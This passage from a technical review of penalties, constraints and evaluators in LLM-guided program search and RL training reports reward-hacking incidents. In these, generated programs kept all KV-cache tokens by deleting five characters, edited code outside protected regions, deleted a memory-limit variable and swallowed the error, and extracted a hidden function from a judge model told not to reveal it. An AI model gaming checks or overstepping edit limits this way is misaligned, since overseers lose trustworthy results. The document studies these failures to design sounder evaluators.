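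Separate normalisation doesn't help if the cost only indicates whether a program is feasible, as in the experiments by Girgis and colleagues. When every program in a group is infeasible, all the costs are equal, so their normalised values are zero. The update then depends only on the objective, whatever λ is.

They tested the method on NAVSIM-v2, a driving benchmark, with a model of 3 billion parameters. A collision that is the car's fault, leaving the drivable area, driving the wrong way or breaking a traffic-light rule reduces the score for a scene to zero. All the methods below use GRPO, and this hard-gated score measures all of them:

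| Training | Real scenes | Synthetic scenes |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond supervised fine-tuning | 0.651 | 0.444 |
| Reward is the hard-gated score | 0.612 | 0.381 |
| Fixed equal weights, normalised separately | 0.490 | 0.370 |
| Adaptive weights, combined first | 0.743 | 0.436 |
| Adaptive weights, normalised separately | 0.774 | 0.516 |

Training directly on the hard-gated score made that score worse on both kinds of scene. Adaptive weights raised the score on both when the reward and costs were normalised separately, but only on the real scenes when they were combined before normalising. Fixed equal weights did worse than the hard gate, so softening the constraints was not enough by itself. Hand-tuned fixed weights reached 0.623 on the real scenes, only slightly above the hard gate. Even the best method in the table stayed within the drivable area in 92.8% of the real scenes, short of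 its 99% target.

Girgis and colleagues also trained models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with short answers as the objective and correctness as one of the constraints. Normalising the rewards separately gave more correct answers at all three model sizes. The model with 7 billion parameters answered 88.7% of problems correctly, compared with 73.1% when training combined the rewards before normalising them. Combining them first also made the answers less than half as long, so training had sacrificed some correctness for brevity.

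### Penalties without a reward for success

If a penalty is the only reward, doing nothing can be the best policy. In the workshop, a schedule that accepts no orders misses no deadlines, so its reward under −λv is 0, equal to A's and higher than B's. The undone work lowers its rank only if the reward includes f.

In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) tested this with proofs in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. A model writes a proof in steps called tactics, and Lean reports an error when a tactic is invalid. Li and Shi trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on problems from miniF2F, a set of competition-style mathematics problems, using five reward signals and three random seeds for each.

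One signal penalized every tactic that caused an error and gave no reward for finishing a proof. The success rate fell to essentially zero on all three seeds. A model can avoid errors by not attempting the proof, which Li and Shi call the *inaction trap*. When they added credit for progress to the penalty, training still collapsed on two seeds but reached a perfect success rate on the third. Training never collapsed with the three signals that had no penalty, even one that gave credit for any valid tactic whether or not it helped. Because the results varied so much, Li and Shi draw conclusions only about which signals avoided collapse, not how well each performed.

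Penalties worked much better alongside a reward for success. On TerminalBench, where an agent carries out tasks by typing commands, Li and Shi compared training on success alone with training that also penalised destructive commands. They used a model of 4 billion parameters and five seeds:

| | Success reward only | Success reward and penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions per episode | 3.71 | 0.66 |
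| Productive actions per episode | about 4 | about 13 |
| Task success | 12.2% | 9.7% |

The agent avoided harm without becoming passive. The difference in success rates is within the variation between seeds, but both rates are too low to tell whether the penalty would interfere with a more capable agent.

Li and Shi attribute the benefit of penalties to the spread of rewards within a group of attempts. When every attempt fails, the success rewards are all equal, but a penalty restores some spread if only some attempts break a rule. They tried this on software bugs too hard for an 8-billion-parameter model. With rewards for success alone, the model took about 1.5 productive actions per attempt throughout training. With penalties for bad habits and credits for good ones, this rose to 6.5 in one run and 11.4 in another, and the model repeated fewer failed commands, but it still fixed essentially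 no bugs. Part of the increase in productive actions was inevitable because the credits directly rewarded some of them.

Credit for progress faces the same difficulty as partial credit in program repair. Two-thirds of the 48 repair tasks that Li and Shi examined had only one failing test, so there was no partial progress to measure. On the rest, a 30-billion-parameter model made 156 attempts and never passed any of the failing tests.

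The Lean problems offered more steps to reward. When Li and Shi gave partial credit each time the number of unproved goals fell, a 4-billion-parameter model reached 90% success after an average of 4.4 training iterations. With a reward only for finished proofs, it took an average of 7.0, excluding one run that collapsed. Li and Shi call the partial credit a potential, but attempts that get further earn more of it in total. Under the formula of Ng and colleagues, with zero potential at the end, every attempt would earn the same total. Failed attempts get different totals only because the partial credit departs from that formula, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the credit is harmless.

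### Failure penalties inside a program search

*From Search to Signal* (Yuan, Zhou and Tang, 2026) measures the effect of failure penalties in a program search that trains its own language model. The system builds on CALM, in which Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct writes programs, an evolutionary search selects among them, and GRPO updates the model during the search. For the travelling salesman problem, each program is a rule for choosing the next city, scored by the average length of the tours it produces on 64 maps.

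Yuan and colleagues' main reward is zero for any program that is invalid or that the search does not keep. For a program that the search keeps, the reward is an estimate of how often it will become a parent. One variant added CALM's penalties for invalid programs, which range from −0.75 for using randomness to −1 for leaving out the explanation of the idea, with −0.85 for crashing. They ran each version with the same seven seeds and generated 2,000 programs per run.

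The penalties made the final result worse in six of the seven paired runs. The average tour length was 6.213 with penalties and 6.193 without them. The mean difference was 0.307%, with a 95% interval from 0.010% to 0.604%. Yuan and colleagues describe these comparisons as exploratory, because they had used results on this problem to choose the main reward. The comparison could therefore favour the version without penalties.

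Normalisation may explain part of the effect. When the pool of parents is full, a program that becomes the new best earns about 0.43 and one that enters in tenth place about 0.04, leaving out an extra term for novel ideas. If the other two programs in the group crash, the advantages are:

| | New best | Tenth place | Each crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes earn 0 | 1.49 | −0.37 | −0.56 |
| Crashes earn −0.85 | 1.14 | 0.54 | −0.84 |

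A reward of zero already discourages crashes when another program in the group does well. The penalty strengthens that effect, but it also makes training encourage the mediocre program instead of discouraging it.

The evidence for this explanation is mixed. When Yuan and colleagues gave the trained models identical prompts, the version with penalties wrote valid programs 89.3% of the time, compared with 81.1% for the other. But it also improved on its best parent in 11.4% of attempts, compared with 8.7%, which the explanation would not predict. The intervals for both differences include zero.

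A model trained with CALM's original reward mostly played safe. That reward is positive for improving on the best parent, zero for matching its score, and negative for doing worse or failing. On the same prompts, this model wrote valid programs 96.5% of the time, but 85.3% of those programs only matched the best parent's score, compared with 7.5% under the main reward. Only 2.9% of all its attempts improved on the parent. The two rewards differ in several ways, so the failure penalties may not explain the difference. Both rewards also use a flat penalty for each type of failure, so the results don't show how a penalty that grows with the violation would perform.

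## Recorded failures of penalised scores

Some programs game a penalised score without exploiting the penalty. If a program breaks a rule but the evaluator computes v = 0 for it, then f − λv equals f at every weight λ, and a hard gate would also accept the program. Relaxing the constraint causes the failure only when the evaluator measures the violation and the program still ranks first. In most of the incidents that developers have described in detail, the evaluator missed the violation.

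### Constraints that the evaluator never measured

A language model that reads a long text stores data about every token in a part of memory called the KV cache. To save memory, a program can evict the tokens that seem least important. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* describes a search for such programs. The evaluator limits how many tokens each program can keep and scores it by how well the model answers questions about the text afterwards.

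Two of four runs each produced a program that scored 95.6 at a setting that should have evicted 88% of the tokens. The model scores 95.7 with nothing evicted. The developers thought the scores were suspiciously close, inspected the tokens and found that both programs had kept all of them. The language model had deleted five characters from the end of a line of code that puts the best tokens last and then discards the others. Without those characters, the line only reorders the tokens.

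The evaluator had never checked the number of tokens against the budget. After the developers added that check and restored the missing characters, the two programs scored 68.2 and 27.0, both below the 69.2 scored by ChunkKV, an existing hand-designed method.

On a text of 4,096 tokens, the two programs kept about 3,600 too many. The hard gate on this search's archive did not help, because its tests measured accuracy, and a program that evicts nothing is very accurate. Once the evaluator counts the tokens a program keeps, a penalty could work as well as a gate.

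Cheng and colleagues saw similar failures in their systems problems. One task was to spread the work of a model made of many specialised parts, called experts, evenly across processors. A program scored high on balance by giving zero weight to 97% of the experts. The evaluator measured how even the load was but didn't check whether every expert was available, so the researchers added a rule that each expert must have at least one replica.

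Another task was to broadcast data between clouds as cheaply as possible. The language model was supposed to improve only the function that finds routes, but it rewrote more of the file. The new program left out some of the data, which cut costs by 90%.

In a third task, which assigned models to processors, the code did contain a memory limit, but the language model deleted the variable that held it. The missing variable caused an exception, an error that normally stops a program, but the rewritten program caught it and continued. A larger λ would not have helped, because the check was in code that the search could edit. A safer evaluator would take the finished assignment and add up the memory itself.

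In automatic program repair, the patches that deleted functionality failed for the same basic reason. A hard gate accepted them because they passed every test.

### Protected code

Cheng and colleagues found that reward hacking was more frequent and more subtle when the language model could rewrite the whole file. They recommend starting with small edits to a marked part of the program, which would have kept the model from changing the memory limit. They ran that task on OpenEvolve, which the KV-cache developers also used.

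The KV-cache developers found that the marks around the editable part did not protect the code outside it. They placed the token-selection function outside the editable part for a later run of 1,500 iterations, but at iteration 1,264 a program took the lead with that function rewritten and the same five characters missing. It scored 95.61 in the second stage of testing. OpenEvolve's default prompt didn't mention the marks, and the code that applied the edits didn't reject changes outside them.

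Restricting edits helps only if the software enforces the restriction. Checking the output is more dependable here, because counting the returned tokens catches the error wherever it is in the code.

### Conditions checked only at some points

A second group of failures occurs when a condition must hold everywhere but the evaluator checks it at only a limited number of points. Georgiev and colleagues call this a "leaky verifier". They encountered it in their first AlphaEvolve problem, which concerned how much a function overlaps with shifted copies of itself. The evaluator estimated the integrals numerically, and AlphaEvolve always produced a highly irregular function with an impossibly high score.

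A numerical integral uses the function's values at a finite number of points, so it misses what happens between them. Georgiev and colleagues say they would now allow only step functions with steps of a fixed width. A computer can integrate these by addition, and the approach improved the known bounds on several related problems.

Their work on triangles in graphs shows how such a leak can improve a program's score. The edge density of a graph is the share of pairs of vertices that are joined, and its triangle density is the share of triples in which all three pairs are joined. The task was to find the lowest possible triangle density at every edge density. Each program supplied 100 graphs. The evaluator plotted them as points, joined the points with straight lines, and scored the program by the area underneath, with a smaller area being better.

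The true curve bulges upward between certain corners. One corner is a graph made of two equal groups, with every edge between the groups and none inside them, which gives an edge density of 1/2 and no triangles. Three equal groups give the next corner, with an edge density of 2/3 and a triangle density of 2/9. Halfway between these corners, the straight line joining them gives a triangle density of 0.111, but the proven minimum is about 0.119. Between the two corners, the area under the line is about 5% smaller than the area under the true curve.

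AlphaEvolve placed its points so that the lines cut off as much of the bulges as possible, which gave it a score better than the true optimum. Georgiev and colleagues noticed because they already knew the optimum, but on an open problem the same result could have looked like a discovery.

They fixed the score by using two facts about the true curve. It never falls as edge density rises, and its slope never exceeds 3. Each point therefore sets an upper limit on the curve to its left and to its right. In the example, the limit halfway between the corners is 2/9, or 0.222. This is much too high, but a limit set this way can never be too low, so a program can improve its score only by supplying graphs that bring the limit closer to the true curve. With this score, AlphaEvolve converged on the correct curve.

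Georgiev and colleagues looked for polynomials with coefficients of 1 and −1 whose smallest absolute value on the unit circle in the complex plane is as large as possible. The evaluator sampled each polynomial at evenly spaced points on the circle. A sampled minimum can be higher than the true one but never lower, so any error favours the program. For example, 1 + z has absolute values of 2, 1 and 1 at three evenly spaced points starting from z = 1. Its sampled minimum is therefore 1, but its true minimum is 0, at z = −1. Georgiev and colleagues rechecked their finished polynomials at more closely spaced points.

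A test set can leave gaps even when no program appears to cheat. A tiling problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad asks for the fewest rectangular tiles that can be placed on an n × n board so that exactly one square in each row and column is left uncovered. The prompt asked AlphaEvolve for a method that works for every n, but the evaluator tested only values of n that were perfect squares. AlphaEvolve found programs that were optimal for all perfect squares. Georgiev and colleagues plot one program's results for other sizes, where its performance was inconsistent.

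A hard gate would have the same problem in all these cases, because it would reject only the violations that the evaluator detects.

### Tolerance as a hidden relaxation

Because computers round numbers, two circles that should just touch may appear to overlap slightly. Designers often allow for this with a small tolerance, τ. A gate that accepts any violation up to τ is already a relaxation, like the ε-comparison described earlier, except that τ never shrinks to zero.

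Suppose a program has to pack 26 circles into a square with the largest possible sum of radii, and the evaluator lets circles overlap or stick out by up to τ. The program can add τ/2 to each radius in any legal packing, which raises the sum by 13τ, or 0.000013 if τ is one millionth. That gain could decide a record, because Georgiev and colleagues report that recent improvements on this problem have been in the later decimal places.

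Subtracting τ from every radius makes any accepted packing legal again and lowers the sum of the radii by 26τ. A claimed record that leads by more than 26τ therefore remains a record after the subtraction. Georgiev and colleagues first published their packings in a simplified version with truncated values, which still improved the third decimal place.

Tolerance can also be hard to see in the code. Georgiev and colleagues print the evaluator for a problem about stacking n blocks of width 1 so that the top one extends as far as possible past the edge of a table. The greatest possible overhang is H/2, where H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. The evaluator uses a tolerance τ in two tests. The stack's centre of mass must be more than τ inside the table's edge, which is stricter than necessary, but the centre of mass of the blocks above any block can be up to τ past that block's edge, which is too lenient.

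Combining these inequalities shows that the evaluator accepts any overhang below

H/2 + τ(H − 2)

With four or more blocks, H is greater than 2, so the evaluator accepts some stacks that would fall. AlphaEvolve did not use this loophole. Its program kept every block 2τ short of the ideal position, which satisfied the stricter test with a margin. The possible gain was tiny, but a program that reads the tolerance and builds it into its answer could exploit a looser tolerance.

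### When the penalty itself is at fault

Some failures come from trading the objective against constraint violations. Google warns that a search may ignore a constraint if its penalty is too small, and agents trained on penalties alone can learn to do nothing. A less obvious failure occurs when the penalty shrinks faster than the benefit of violating the constraint.

Georgiev and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to pack copies of a shape into the smallest possible container of the same shape. The score to minimise was the scale of the container plus the total area of overlap. They say they chose the penalty so that no locally optimal arrangement could contain an overlap.

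Whether penalising overlap area prevents overlaps from improving the total score depends on how the shapes touch. If one unit square moves 0.01 into another along a full side, the overlap has an area of 0.01. If a square turned by 45 degrees pushes a corner 0.01 into another square's side, the overlap has an area of only 0.0001. If either move shrinks the container's scale by 0.005, the first makes the total score worse by 0.005, but the second improves it by 0.0049.

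The penalty on corner overlaps therefore behaves like the squared penalty on the oversized circle. Penalising the depth of the overlap would avoid the problem. The formula seems to have done no harm in practice. When Johann Schellhorn later analysed and refined the record packings of 11 and 12 hexagons, the main criticism was that one was not fully symmetric.

The weight is harder to choose when part of the score is a matter of judgement. *Even with AI, Bijection Discovery is Still Hard* (Brown, He and colleagues, 2025) used OpenEvolve to look for bijections, rules that pair each object in one set with exactly one object in another. Mathematicians want a rule that explains why the two sets have the same size. But the language models sometimes listed both sets in full and paired the objects in order, which gives a valid bijection but doesn't explain why the sizes match.

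The evaluator ran each program on a small case and measured the share of targets it reached, the share of its outputs that were distinct and the share that were valid. It averaged these into an empirical score. A language model judge gave 0 to programs that paired objects by their position in a list. It also scored how simple the rule was and whether the code matched its description. The final score was a weighted average of the empirical score and the judge's score.

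Suppose the judge's weight is w. A cheating program with an empirical score of 1 and a judge's score of 0 gets 1 − w. An honest program might reach 8 of 14 targets, with all its outputs valid and six of them repeats. Its empirical score is (8/14 + 8/14 + 1)/3 = 0.714. If the judge gives it 0.6, the honest program ranks first only when w is above about 0.32:

| Judge's weight w | Cheating program | Honest program |
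|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.62 |

A high weight increases the effect of the judge's errors on the final score. At w = 0.8, an error of 0.2 by the judge changes the final score by 0.16, while the honest program would gain only 0.06 by reaching all six missing targets. At w = 0.2, the same error changes the score by 0.04, and reaching the missing targets would add 0.23.

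On an open problem about lattice paths, the judges at first focused on redefining one of the quantities because its definition in the prompt was slightly unusual. The models also kept replacing the program with a famous map, which they wrongly presented as a solution. Brown and colleagues corrected both problems through careful prompting. The search then found a higher-scoring program, but that program did not use a genuine algorithm for the bijection.

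The system could avoid part of this difficulty by rejecting every program that pairs objects by position and ranking the rest mainly by the empirical score. The judge would then have to decide only whether a program pairs objects this way, which is a fairly clear question, and a high rating for elegance could not make up for missing targets. The system would still reject a legitimate program whenever the judge wrongly decided that it paired objects by position.

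### How users closed other loopholes

An extra penalty can also repair a faulty score. Georgiev and colleagues looked for a convex polygon in which every corner has at least four other corners at the same distance from it. A program could make the distances look nearly equal by moving some corners very close together. The team therefore divided the error by the square of the shortest side. If that side becomes ten times shorter, the same error counts 100 times as much.

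Other loopholes were easier to close with a hard constraint. In the search for touching cylinders, the search could exploit rounding errors by making cylinders nearly parallel, so the evaluator required all contacts to lie inside a cube with sides of 100. In the "happy ending" problem, an arrangement scored minus infinity if two points were too close together or three were almost in a line, so that the evaluator could count the convex polygons reliably.

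The tiling problem combined both approaches. The evaluator gave overlapping tiles an infinite penalty. Otherwise, the score was the number of tiles plus the total amount by which the number of uncovered squares in each row and column differed from one. The obvious cheat is to cover the whole board with one tile. On a 36 × 36 board, this leaves each of the 36 rows and 36 columns one uncovered square short, so it scores 1 + 72 = 73. The best legal tiling scores 45, so the penalty is large enough to stop this cheat.

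One loophole came from a rule that existed only as an instruction. Georgiev and colleagues had AlphaEvolve write programs that guessed a hidden mathematical function. A program earned 1,000 points for a correct guess, lost 1 point for each function value it looked up, and lost 10 points for each question it asked a language model that knew the function. The prompt told that model never to reveal the function.

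The programs evolved to phrase questions so that the model repeated the function in its answer. For example, the model might begin by saying that it was easy to decide whether 1/(x + 6) was periodic. The best programs then differed in how quickly they extracted the function this way. Georgiev and colleagues fixed this by accepting only "yes" or "no" and treating anything else as "yes". The model could no longer reveal the function, but it often answered hard questions wrongly, so the feedback became noisier.

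### Exact checks after the search

A common safeguard is to search with a relaxed or approximate score and accept an answer only if it passes a separate, exact check. Georgiev and colleagues did this for the kissing number, the greatest number of unit spheres that can touch a central one without overlapping. The evaluator penalised each pair of spheres by the depth of their overlap. Rounding errors often prevent the total penalty from reaching zero, so the search aimed for less than about 10⁻²⁰. At that level, a mathematical argument could prove that the arrangement can be turned into an exact one. In 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve raised the record from 592 spheres to 593.

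A small violation does not always show that an exact solution exists. In another problem, the average of every polynomial up to a certain degree over a set of points on a sphere had to match its average over the whole sphere. Georgiev and colleagues accepted any arrangement with an error below 10⁻⁸, and some of these improved on the published records for the number of points. They call the arrangements high-precision candidates and leave the proof that exact solutions exist nearby to future work.

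An exact check may be too slow to use on every candidate. In one Fourier analysis problem, the score depended on the last point where a function changes sign. Georgiev and colleagues tried both a fast evaluator that used ordinary computer arithmetic and a slower, more reliable one that used exact fractions. AlphaEvolve built some of these functions from double roots, where the curve touches zero without crossing it. Ordinary arithmetic is risky at such points. Lowering (x − a)² by only 10⁻¹⁶ makes it negative over an interval 2 × 10⁻⁸ wide, and a quick check could easily miss the two sign changes this creates.

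Requiring proof lowered the volume that could be claimed in a three-dimensional version of the moving sofa problem, which asks for the largest object that can pass through a corridor with two turns. Georgiev and colleagues estimate the volume of AlphaEvolve's best object at 1.84. For a rigorous figure, they divided the object into small cells and counted only those that provably stayed inside the corridor throughout the journey, which gave a volume of at least 1.81. This is still larger than the better of two earlier designs, which had an estimated volume of 1.77.

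### Effort that a final check cannot recover

An exact check at the end prevents the search from returning an invalid program, but it can't recover the time already spent on invalid programs. If a workshop search uses a low penalty weight and builds mainly on schedule C, the final check may reject all of C's descendants. The search then has to return A, which it may have found near the beginning.

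The long KV-cache run lost time because an invalid program led the ranking for the last 236 iterations, about 16% of the run. At iteration 1,073, the run had a valid program that scored 90.70 in the second stage of testing, about half a point below the developers' best design. The invalid program took the lead at iteration 1,264. The developers went back to the records and reported the earlier, valid program.

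Repairing the invalid program afterwards may not help much. Once a program keeps every token, its method of ranking them no longer affects the score, so selection by score no longer improves or preserves that method. This may explain why one of the repaired programs from the shorter runs scored only 27.0. Those runs might not have done better with the check in place, though, since the two runs without the exploit ended at 28.9 and 20.6, well below the 68.2 of the other repaired program.

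Checking earlier would limit the waste. Counting tokens takes almost no compute, so the evaluator can do it for every candidate. A slow exact check can wait until a program is about to become the new best, which happens rarely. In the ten searches for compact agent memories described earlier, the best program changed only 26 times in total. The search can still keep infeasible programs as possible parents if they are meant to lead to better feasible ones, but it should record their violations and never count them as the best answer so far.
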